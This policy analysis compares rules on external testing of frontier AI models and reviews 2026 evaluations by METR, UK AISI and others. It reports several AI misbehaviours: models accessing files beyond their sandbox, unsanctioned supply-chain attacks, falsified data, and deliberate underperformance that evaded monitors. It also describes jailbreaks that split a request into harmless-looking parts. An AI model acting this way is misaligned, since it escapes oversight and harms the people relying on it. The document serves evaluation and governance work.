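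The order does not specify whether the 30 days include the time the NSA spends deciding if a model is covered. The unpublished framework may settle this. The published texts on testing by CAISI and UK AISI do not set a number of days.

California and New York both require a large frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes California's rule, and New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same words. A company that planned to bring in outside evaluators a month after launch could truthfully report that none had been involved and still meet the deadline.

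Under the RAISE Act, sharing a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. A developer can therefore give evaluators access months before launch without having to publish the report early.

### A worked calendar

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical Signatory, plans to release Alder 5 in the EU, California and New York on Monday 1 March 2027. Alder is a large frontier developer. Alder 5 is much more capable than Alder 4, so it does not qualify for the exemption for similarly safe or safer models. The RAISE Act will have been in force for two months.

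| Date in 2027 | Step | Duty or suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 4 January | Alder opens a public call for evaluators | Suggested, as the EU Code's example of an early search |
| Friday 29 January | The call completes 20 business days | Suggested |
| Monday 1 February | Outside testing starts | Alder's choice |
| Monday 15 February | Last day for Alder to confirm its Framework, the document describing how it manages systemic risk | EU duty |
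| Friday 26 February | Outside testing completes 20 business days | Suggested, as the EU Code's example of enough time |
| Before release on Monday 1 March | Alder completes the full assessment, including outside tests, and judges the risks acceptable | EU duty |
| Monday 1 March | Last day for the transparency reports | Duty in California and New York |
| Wednesday 1 September | Last day for the updated Model Report, if Alder 5 is still among Alder's most capable models and no exception applies | EU duty |

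Alder must also give the AI Office its first Model Report by 1 March, although the Office may accept an interim version for up to 15 business days. The extra time is only for the report, so Alder must still finish the tests before launch.

Every date before 15 February is flexible. If Alder already had qualified evaluators for each risk, it could skip the public call and start testing in January. The call matters mainly if it finds no qualified evaluators, because Alder could then cite it to claim the exemption for a failed search.

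The schedule is feasible in theory but has no slack. Alder would have one weekend to choose evaluators, check their security and sign contracts, and another to study their findings and decide whether to launch. The business-day counts also don't account for public holidays, so an American evaluator that took Presidents' Day off on 15 February would complete its twentieth business day on launch day. If the tests revealed a serious problem, Alder would have to postpone the release or argue that the problem was acceptable.

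A more realistic plan might allow three weeks for selection and contracts and two weeks for repairs and retesting. Alder would then have to open the call on 30 November 2026, 13 weeks before launch. A search that left no time for repairs would fit poorly with the Code's requirement to search early.

An early release to partners would make the calendar tighter. Suppose the US government decided that Alder 5 was a covered frontier model, and Alder planned to give it to several banks on 15 February. The government's window could then open on 16 January at the earliest. The release to the banks would probably count as deployment under the RAISE Act, because they would be using the model to protect their own systems and not mainly to evaluate it. Alder's New York report would then be due on 15 February, halfway through the outside tests. If one of the banks was in the EU, Alder might also have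 to complete the full assessment by that date.

### Models used only inside the company

Suppose Alder's engineers began using Alder 5 in December, three months before the planned launch, to write code, run experiments and help evaluate other models. It could already cause harm, for example if someone stole it or it evaded the company's controls. The RAISE Act lists "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms" among the risks of internal use that developers must manage. The EU Code asks Signatories to guard against a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage its work.

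The EU Code comes closest to requiring outside tests at this stage. A Signatory may continue to use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and the glossary's definition of "use" includes the Signatory's own use. The Signatory must base that judgement on a risk analysis that includes model evaluations, so internal use arguably requires the same outside tests as a release.

The narrower reading is stronger because Measure 1.2 requires the full assessment before release and when one of the conditions for an update applies. At other times it requires lighter checks that "need not adhere to Appendix 3", which contains the duty to use outsiders. Alder could run one of these checks without outsiders on the day its staff got access to the model. A worrying result should lead Alder to widen the assessment or carry out a full one, but the Code does not set a score at which it must bring in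 outsiders.

In both states, a large frontier developer's published framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", the use of third parties and the management of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists these as separate items for California. Neither law requires a third party to assess internal use. Alder could therefore state in its framework that it hires outsiders only before a public release.

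Large frontier developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Under California's law, the developer may specify another reasonable schedule, while in New York the state office must agree to the change. Officials could learn about Alder 5 from these summaries well before launch, but the summaries would contain only Alder's own findings unless it had chosen to involve someone else.

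The remaining option is voluntary testing. CAISI has evaluated unreleased models, and the June order invites developers to discuss models under development, although the order's benchmark covers only hacking. Outside the five regimes, an auditor hired under the White House accord might examine how Alder supervises Alder 5 in December, but would not have to test the model.

A company that never released a model could therefore use it for years without an outside evaluation. This matters in practice if the model is good at AI research, because the company might get much of the model's benefit by using it to build the next one.

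### The case for earlier testing

An outside test in the last month before launch comes after the developer has made most of the important decisions. It has paid for the training, promised the model to customers and perhaps booked the launch event. If evaluators find a serious flaw then, addressing it would require an expensive delay. If they found it during training, the developer could change the training data or method, and its staff would know about the danger before relying on the model.

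The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on every frontier company to have independent evaluators working inside it to assess its training and oversight practices as well as its models. Evaluators who were already there when staff began using Alder 5 would not have to wait for a launch date to begin testing. The letter is a request, so each company would still decide when to let evaluators in.

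At least one large developer now wants compulsory testing before release. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that the law require governments to test the most advanced models at that stage. It also calls for a discussion about whether to ban the most dangerous capabilities. Testing before release would leave the same gap as the EU Code unless the law also counted extensive internal use as release.

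Developers and their allies reply that testing takes time in a market where a few weeks matter. PBS News suggested that a longer government window might have seemed too burdensome for such a competitive industry. When Trump rejected the May draft of the order, which had a 90-day window, he said he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China.

Hayes and colleagues point out that if the next model fixes a known security flaw, a 30-day hold leaves businesses exposed to it for another month. But they add that a delay usually affects all customers at once, so it seldom gives one business an advantage over another. However, because the order has no penalty for opting out, a developer that skips the review could launch up to a month before a rival that waits. This is a good argument for applying the same rule to all developers.

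The objection about delay is strongest against tests that start when the model is otherwise ready. If evaluators received an early version of Alder 5 in December, they could build and debug their tests while Alder finished training, then spend February testing the version Alder meant to release, and the launch might not be delayed at all. Security fixes are also manageable, because under the EU Code a small fix that does not materially increase any risk should not require a new outside test.

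Earlier testing has drawbacks. Results from a half-trained model may be out of date within weeks, so evaluators have to repeat some of the work. Earlier testing also gives more people access to a model while its safeguards may be unfinished. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and a team that spends six months inside one company cannot test its competitors' models. In its letter, the Forum asks each company to embed several organisations with different expertise, which would add to the shortage.

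One compromise would be to require an outside test when a company decides to use a model extensively internally, a decision the state laws already treat like deployment. This would avoid testing every intermediate version. But neither state defines "extensively", and staff typically start using a new model gradually, so companies and regulators would probably disagree about when the test was due. Running the test during the first weeks of internal use would reduce the delay but would allow some exposure to the model's risks before the results arrived.

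## What evaluators have received in practice

In 2026 private evaluators usually tested unreleased models through an API, with some extra information from the developer. Two of METR's published accounts give the length of access, which was 10 business days in both cases, half the EU Code's example of 20. Some evaluators could also read the model's hidden reasoning or use a version with fewer safeguards. Most of the public evidence concerns Anthropic and OpenAI. It comes from evaluators' summaries and from system cards, the safety and capability reports that developers publish with their models.

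### Testing before 2026

In late 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on biology, hacking and software development, and published reports on both models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, relying mostly on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had cut the time it gave its staff and outside groups for safety testing from months to days.

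That month Fortune (2025) asked Google whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to US or UK government evaluators. Google did not answer directly, which Fortune described as a potential violation of the Seoul Commitments.

Later in 2025 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged it a low-risk improvement on earlier models. It estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

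### METR's tests of the Mythos models

Before Anthropic released three of its Mythos models in June, September and November 2026, METR tested whether they could automate AI research and development. Of the EU Code's four main risks, this capability is closest to loss of control, because a company might struggle to supervise models that did most of its research.

For Mythos 5, METR (2026) had API access and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not establish a limit. The model still misread some subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier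 research projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

Anthropic wrote in its system card that METR's testing "was consistent with" Anthropic's conclusion that the model remained well below the level of the company's human engineers. This is accurate, but it leaves out that METR failed to find the model's upper limit.

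METR got more for Mythos 5.1 in September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reproduces METR's findings, the company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had API access with visible reasoning for 10 business days. It used three tests:

- Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.
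- Sunlight measures how well an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report on it.
- Language Model Conceptual Argumentation tests reasoning about abstract arguments.

Mythos 5.1 did much better than Anthropic's earlier models on the Speedrun but remained below expert level on the other two tests, which demand more judgement. METR concluded that the model would noticeably speed up researchers but probably could not replace them on projects lasting several weeks.

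METR's judgement in this assessment was independent, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and used its own tests as a supplement, since it could hardly have rerun 212 benchmarks in ten days. METR thought Anthropic might have optimised the model's training for tasks like the Speedrun, which would make the result weaker evidence of general research ability. Access to the relevant training data, which is on the EU Code's list, might have settled this. METR also used a source it could not disclose, so readers cannot judge how much its conclusions depend on that source.

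METR (2026) describes the agreement as unpaid. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The work was not meant to check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. Anthropic nevertheless cited the findings as consistent with its own assessment that the risk from automated research remained low.

The terms were similar for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later. METR (2026) again had API access for 10 business days. It used five tasks this time and did not try to assess the model's alignment.

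METR (2026) finished its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release on 9 November. It tested an early snapshot, which gave Anthropic time to respond to the findings but also to change the model. METR thought the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and that it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

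By the time of the release, METR had also published a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. METR had not attempted such an estimate when it tested Mythos 5.1. API tests can measure how a model performs on set tasks, but its effect on a company's research also depends on how staff use it. Mowshowitz used the new estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of the company's risk thresholds. That would have been harder to argue from the API tests alone.

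### The UK institute's test of GPT-5.5

UK AISI tested the hacking ability of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026. The institute used "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network, which it had also used to test Claude Mythos Preview. *How good is Mythos?* quotes the institute as saying it uses such simulations because capture-the-flag puzzles test skills in isolation, while a real attack requires chaining dozens of steps across several machines.

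The institute also took part in testing the model's safeguards but could not finish. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem that emerged with the safeguards against cyber misuse, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak (a technique for getting past safeguards). But UK AISI could not properly run the tests it needed "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

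Transformer argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This is largely right about the final safeguards, because although outsiders took part in OpenAI's campaigns, OpenAI ran them and reported the results. The lack of independent results on the safeguards does not undermine the institute's findings on hacking ability, because a model can be just as capable whether or not its filters work.

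Safeguards are difficult to test on a tight schedule because developers may still be changing them just before launch. An evaluator that finds a weakness needs access again to check the fix. A developer could reserve a few days for this check, but it would then have to freeze the safeguards earlier or delay the launch.

Safety incidents during testing, as well as developers' refusals, can limit government evaluations. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation work could resume. By then it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design.

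Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 were released during the pause, which also overlapped with the dispute over British access that Kelly reported. Even with full cooperation from developers, the institute might have been unable to run its most dangerous tests on these models.

### Other tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models

METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol describes some of the deepest access on the public record. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the raw chain of thought, a setup guide for its agent software and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR (2026) warned that its measurement of the model's skill on software tasks depended heavily on METR's analytical choices. As with the earlier Codex model, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

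OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. UK AISI observed unsanctioned supply-chain attacks and similar actions in a minority of cases even when the instructions explicitly stated the task's limits, so unclear instructions cannot easily explain them. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol.

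Astra's written reasoning is shorter and more compressed than Sol's, according to Futurum Group. In adversarial tests, Astra could also underperform on purpose without being caught by monitors built to detect it. The chain of thought may therefore become less useful to evaluators even if developers continue to provide access to it. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

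UK AISI tested Claude Opus 5 on its simulated networks before the model's release in July, and Anthropic reported this testing alongside five evaluations of its own. UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before release, although Anthropic said the model had the strongest cyber capabilities of any it had released. The Mythos 5.2 card in November again included a section on UK AISI's testing.

For the September release, contractors instead attacked the safeguards of Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It reported 11 possible breaks but no universal jailbreak, and it never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

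Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that one of the 11 cases involved identifying and repairing a flaw, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that seemed harmless on their own. Four of these led to a working exploit, but only with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects weaker models to do about as well unaided. That is plausible, but testing the weaker model alone would give better evidence.

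10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts to Fable 5.1 and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. Using an automated attacker, Gray Swan got useful information from 2 of 200 questions and no working exploits in 24 other scenarios. These results are good evidence about the model's filters but weak evidence about what the model could do without them.

Another outside partner, which Anthropic did not name, let Fable 5.1 send code to a compiler outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the model. The partner discovered that in one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. It then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity because the model had not hidden its actions or altered anything outside the evaluation.

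Anthropic acknowledged that external evaluators had caught this and other recent incidents that the internal evaluations described in its card had missed. This is some of the best evidence on record for outside testing. A developer's tests reflect its assumptions about what could go wrong, and an outsider's test environment may put the model in a situation the developer had not considered.

### xAI and Google

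Public accounts give much less detail about the other two developers. For Grok 4.20, xAI (2026) gave unnamed outside evaluators an early version of the model. The evaluators tested the boundary between requests it refused and requests it answered, focusing on catastrophic risk. The card's description of this work omits how long they had and what they found.

In its July card for Grok 4.5, xAI distinguishes internal evaluations from "third-party public benchmarks", but a benchmark that outsiders wrote is still an internal test if the developer runs it. The overview of xAI's safety tests in the August card for Grok 4.6 does not mention outside evaluators either. The EU Code's duty to use external evaluators applies to xAI, but the Code does not require xAI to name them in these cards.

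According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Google DeepMind often mentions third-party assessments without naming the evaluators. Outsiders then cannot check the evaluators' qualifications or look for the evaluators' own accounts of the work. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, from November 2025, covers CBRN risks, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, and describes an exploratory approach to misalignment.

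The table summarises the main tests from 2026. A dash means that the accounts described here do not give the detail.

| Model and release | Outside evaluator | Access | Time | Before release? | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20, April | Unnamed | Early version | — | Yes | Results appeared in xAI's card |
| GPT-5.5, April | UK AISI | Simulated network attacks; could not verify the final safeguards | — | Yes, for the safeguards | — |
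| Mythos 5, June | METR | API and a little extra information | — | Yes | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | METR | API, "railfree" version, raw chain of thought | — | — | OpenAI had to approve METR's post |
| Opus 5, July | UK AISI | Simulated network attacks | — | Yes | Results appeared in Anthropic's card |
| Mythos 5.1, September | METR | API, visible reasoning, internal results, interview | 10 business days | Yes | Anthropic could edit; METR signed off |
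| Fable 5.1, September | Trajectory Labs | Attacks on the safeguarded model | About 74 hours | Yes | Results appeared in Anthropic's card |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Simulated tasks | — | — | Results appeared in OpenAI's card |
| Opus 5.5, September | METR | API | 10 business days | Yes | Anthropic could edit; METR signed off |
| Mythos 5.2, November | METR | API and some internal information | Finished almost seven weeks earlier | Yes | Anthropic could edit; METR signed off |

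### Comparison with the EU Code

METR had 10 business days to evaluate Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, half the suggested time. This alone does not show that Anthropic breached the Code, since METR could reuse some tests, including Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. But METR had said in June that it needed more time to assess Mythos 5 confidently. If Anthropic relied on METR to meet the Code's duty for loss of control, it would have to explain why 10 business days were enough.

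Days of access also measure effort imperfectly. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours on Fable 5.1, which is about nine working days for one person or about two for a team of five. A tester who runs thousands of automated attempts can do more in a week than one who types each prompt by hand.

Three of METR's accounts give enough detail about what the developer supplied to allow a comparison with Appendix 3.4. A dash means that METR did not list the item.

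| Item in Appendix 3.4 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, gradients and logits | — | — | — |
| Chain of thought | — | Raw | Visible reasoning |
| Version with the fewest safeguards | Fewer safeguards than the public Fable 5 | "Railfree" version | Fewer safeguards than the public Fable 5.1 |
| Relevant training data | — | — | — |
| Past results and other information | A small amount | Updated questionnaire answers | 212 benchmark scores, questionnaire and interview |
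| Compute budget | — | — | — |
| Engineering support | — | Setup guide for agent software | — |

The developers mostly provided what an evaluator needs to find out what a model can do. They did not report sharing the internal data that might reveal whether a model is hiding something. These priorities were reasonable for METR's question about automating research, though the missing training data left one result in doubt. They would be less suitable for evaluating deception. The omission of logits is more puzzling, since *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists output probabilities among the things frontier companies could provide today.

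The Code also requires an outside test for each systemic risk, but the public accounts cover the risks unevenly. Anthropic's own test of harmful manipulation put a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards in the range for its second risk tier. The company called the result inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people. An outside study with human participants would be especially useful, but the card's executive summary does not mention any outside test of this risk. Anthropic says that external evaluators contribute to its decisions on systemic risks, so it may have commissioned work it did not publish.

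Better access would not solve every problem, such as a shortage of hard tasks. METR could not find the upper limit of Mythos 5 partly because it had too few hard tasks ready to use. It had a similar difficulty with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to exceed 16 hours on METR's time-horizon measure. The Decoder reported that results above that level are too unreliable for precise comparisons. Evaluators can write harder tasks before a developer gives them access, so funding that work might help more than a few extra days with the model.

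### Testing without a developer's help

Several independent organisations that tested the public version of Fable 5 in June reported that they could not fully evaluate it because it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A low score could therefore reflect the filters or the substitute model. Anthropic also required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, so some evaluators withheld their private test questions.

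Developers also give early access to companies that want to try a model for their own purposes. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The security company Palo Alto Networks said it had "early, unbounded access" to some of the latest frontier models. Such partners may find serious flaws, but most are probably checking whether the product suits their business. The number of partners shows that developers can give many outsiders access to an unreleased model when they want to.

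### Surveys of outside testing

Surveys of outside testing are mostly qualitative. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records which dangers each company had tested for, how much detail it had published and whether outsiders had contributed. The July 2025 edition lists METR's work as an addition to OpenAI's own five tests of AI self-improvement. The survey also lists Apollo Research's testing alongside a 30-page alignment assessment, and marks some companies as having no evaluation for a given danger. The November edition includes an assessment of hacking skills by the security firm Pattern Labs. The survey relies on what companies publish, so it may miss confidential tests.

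*Frontier AI Auditing* found in January 2026 that outsiders had rarely received access to unreleased models more than a few weeks before launch. METR's early work on Mythos 5.2 was an exception.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that most outside evaluations have not included access to the developer's live internal systems. An evaluator with only an API cannot check how much freedom the company gives a model in its own networks, which matters for the risks of internal use. The paper also quotes the companies' safety frameworks, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". This wording, like that of the Seoul Commitments, leaves the decision to the company.

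The Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four of the company's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are. It does not evaluate the models, so it cannot establish whether the outside tests were of good quality.

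### Gaps in the public record

Much of the testing is not public. CAISI and UK AISI have published only some of their results, and the Model Reports that companies send to the AI Office, which describe evaluators' access, are confidential. A developer may also have used several outside evaluators without mentioning them in its model card, or left the least favorable test out of an otherwise detailed one.

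Third parties can also restrict what developers disclose. Anthropic said that partners had made two further observations of concerning behaviour by its models, but that it needed a third party's approval to describe them. It considered both less concerning than the sandbox incident, but readers cannot check that assessment.

There is also little evidence about whether any of the five regimes improved access. Anthropic says it engages external evaluators as part of its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with the EU Code and SB 53. This suggests that the two regimes influence its testing. But outside evaluators were already testing frontier models before either regime took effect, and METR's agreements with Anthropic might exist even without the regimes.

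The published accounts are too few and too uneven for a comparison over time. Both of METR's 10-day periods came after the European Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026, and METR's account of Mythos 5 in June does not give the number of days. Anthropic shared more information for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5, which might reflect the new powers, METR's complaint in June or a longer working relationship.

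## Access after release and protection for evaluators

The EU Code requires developers to give outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, and it bars developers from suing or banning those evaluators over their work. None of the other four regimes includes either requirement. The access programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise to researchers fall short of the Code's terms because they offer only credits to use public models under the companies' ordinary rules.

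### What Measure 3.5 requires

Measure 3.5 of the Code covers post-market monitoring, which lasts from a model's release until its withdrawal. Most of the methods it lists are only examples, such as bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws), anonymous reporting channels and public leaderboards. Access for evaluators is a firm duty. Samwald and colleagues require a Signatory to give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to:

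1. the most capable version on the market for the systemic risk in question
2. that version's chain of thought, if available
3. the matching version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and its chain of thought if available

"Free" probably means free of charge. The second draft called for "non-restrictive" access. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register that argues the developers' side, objected to this. The final text drops the phrase and lets Signatories impose security measures.

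The duty to offer access after release does not apply to a risk for which the model is similarly safe or safer. Unlike the duty to test before release, it has no exemption for a Signatory that searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none. If Alder, the invented Signatory, launched a model without an outside CBRN test for that reason, it would still have to offer access afterwards.

Evaluators can expect less help after release. Measure 3.5 does not mention activations, gradients or engineering support, and it does not refer to the appendix that covers them. It also applies only once a model is on the market, so it gives outsiders no access to models that a company uses only internally.

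A Signatory may provide access through an API, on its premises, on hardware it supplies or by publishing the model's weights. It must publish "suitable criteria for assessing applications". The criteria, the number of evaluators and the security measures may differ for each of the three kinds of access. For example, Alder could give 50 academics access to the released model but only three vetted laboratories access to the helpful-only version. The Code does not specify how many evaluators are enough, how quickly a Signatory must answer an application or whether it must explain a refusal.

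### How this differs from testing before release

Tests before release inform the decision to launch, and access after release helps show whether that decision is still justified and whether the Signatory needs to update its Model Report.

The Signatory chooses the evaluators both before and after release. Before release, it looks for organisations that meet the Code's qualifications and has them test for particular risks. After release, evaluators apply under criteria the Signatory writes and publishes, and they can propose questions the Signatory had not thought to ask.

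The rules on test data also change after release. Before release, a Signatory may not store or analyse an evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission. After release, it may store and analyse the results, but only to assess and reduce the model's systemic risk, and it needs permission to train on the inputs or outputs. The looser rule makes sense because people are already using the model and the developer may need to fix a flaw quickly.

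Whether evaluators can publish pre-release findings depends largely on their contract. The Code says evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings, but existing confidentiality obligations still apply. It sets no limit on how long a developer may delay a pre-release report. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. After release, a Signatory can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

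### The promise not to retaliate

Under Measure 3.5, Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing a model or publishing findings. Legal retaliation would include a lawsuit for breaching the terms of service, and technical retaliation would include closing an evaluator's account. The promise holds as long as the evaluators:

1. do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the Signatory expressly permits it
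2. do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law, and if they do access such data, collect only what they need, do not spread it and delete it as soon as the law allows
3. do not deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
4. do not use their findings to threaten the Signatory, users or others in the supply chain
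5. follow the Signatory's public procedure for responsible disclosure of flaws

That procedure must include the 30-day limit, which runs from the day the Signatory learns of the findings. Disclosure can be delayed longer only if the delay is "exceptionally necessary", for example because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. A developer could invoke this exception often, since disclosing almost any working method for getting dangerous help from a model increases the risk until the developer blocks that method.

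It is unclear whether the promise protects a researcher who tests the model through an ordinary paid account. The text refers to "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those the Signatory has admitted. On that reading, the Signatory chooses who is protected from its retaliation. A researcher could reply that the glossary defines independence as a lack of ties to the Signatory and does not mention selection.

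The promise also does not cover commercial retaliation. A developer that disliked a report could decline to hire the same evaluator for its next model.

### A worked example

Suppose Alder releases Alder 5 on 1 March 2027 and gives a university researcher free access to the released version and its chain of thought. In June the researcher finds that the model refuses a direct request for help growing a dangerous pathogen, but answers in 17 of 20 attempts when the request is split into six harmless-looking parts.

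On Monday 7 June the researcher sends Alder the transcripts through Alder's disclosure procedure. Alder may study them to improve its filters, but it needs permission to train Alder 5 on them. It must not sue the researcher or close the account. It must also consider whether the finding undermines its case for the model's safety. If it does, Alder must assess the model again and update the Model Report.

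The 30 business days end on Monday 19 July, ignoring public holidays. If Alder has fixed the flaw by then, the researcher can publish the full method. If it hasn't, Alder will probably ask for more time because the method could help someone make a weapon. The researcher could offer to publish the success rate and a general description of the method but withhold the prompts. Alder would find it harder to argue that this version materially increases the risk.

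The Code does not say who decides if they still disagree. A researcher who published anyway might lose the protection, because following the procedure is one of its conditions. A researcher who demanded money to stay silent would also lose it, but one who told Alder that the paper will appear on 19 July under the agreed timetable would not.

The same method might work on other companies' models. Alder's procedure covers only Alder, so the researcher would have to warn each of the other developers separately or risk exposing their models on 19 July. *FLARE-AI* (2026) says that efforts to catalogue AI flaws and incidents are fragmented.

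### What Signatories offer

Anthropic and OpenAI run researcher access programmes. The table compares Measure 3.5 with the terms in Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* and OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.

| | Measure 3.5 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | "Adequate" free access | Usually $1,000 in API credits | Up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months |
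| Released model | Most capable version on the market | Standard models | Publicly available models |
| Hidden chain of thought | Yes, if available | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Version with the fewest safeguards | Yes | Excluded | Not offered |
| Selection | Published criteria | Safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority; it may reject an application for any reason | Fit with the programme's priorities; applicants need a research organisation or nonprofit behind them |
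| Protection | No legal or technical retaliation, on five conditions | No exemption from the usage policy | No exemption; suspended researchers may appeal |

Both programmes are older than the Code. Anthropic substantially revised its programme in July 2024, and OpenAI reopened applications in early 2025. Neither company presents its programme as a way to comply with Measure 3.5, so the gaps in the table do not prove a breach. But neither programme would meet the measure on its own, because neither gives evaluators a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

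Anthropic says it reserves nonpublic models for a "very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". Taken literally, this leaves evaluators no way to get a helpful-only model after release. Researchers who want to attack the safeguards can apply to a bug bounty programme. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption from the usage policy. The exemption route favours people with connections inside the company, who may be less independent.

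OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of how it meets the Code. It says OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", but it does not promise free access after release or set criteria for evaluators. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer could easily make a firmer commitment. Its hypothetical developer promises evaluators access to its most capable model versions, their reasoning, and versions with minimal safeguards. The full framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more, but a confidential programme would not satisfy the duty to publish criteria.

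Google and Mistral AI do not appear to have published criteria either. It is unclear whether Amazon, Microsoft or xAI has done so.

Measure 3.5 leaves the selection criteria for evaluators to each Signatory, so the companies did not need to wait for the AI Office. They may have delayed because the Office was still working out in June 2026 what it expected of evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, planned for July, on the independence and qualifications of external evaluators.

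Developers already vet outsiders for access to less restricted models for cyber defence. eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* reports that verified defenders can use versions of GPT-5.5 that are less restricted than the public model. A smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks on computer systems. These users are mostly securing systems rather than evaluating the model, but the programme shows that a developer can check outsiders' credentials and offer them different levels of access.

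### The other regimes

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments pledged to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. A bug bounty would probably satisfy this pledge. Anthropic runs bounties for security vulnerabilities and for weaknesses in its classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. The pledge does not entitle researchers to see a model's hidden reasoning or use a helpful-only model, and it does not protect them from retaliation.

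The US and UK government institutes can test models before and after release, but the timing affects what their tests can achieve. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports a dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind said that it was fulfilling the Seoul Commitments and that UK AISI and other third parties had tested the model, but Google had shared the model with UK AISI only after releasing it in March 2025. Testing at that stage could still improve the safeguards, but it could not inform the decision to launch.

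The published texts on government testing have no equivalent of the 30-day rule. A limit on developers would not necessarily get results published, because administration officials, rather than developers, reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports.

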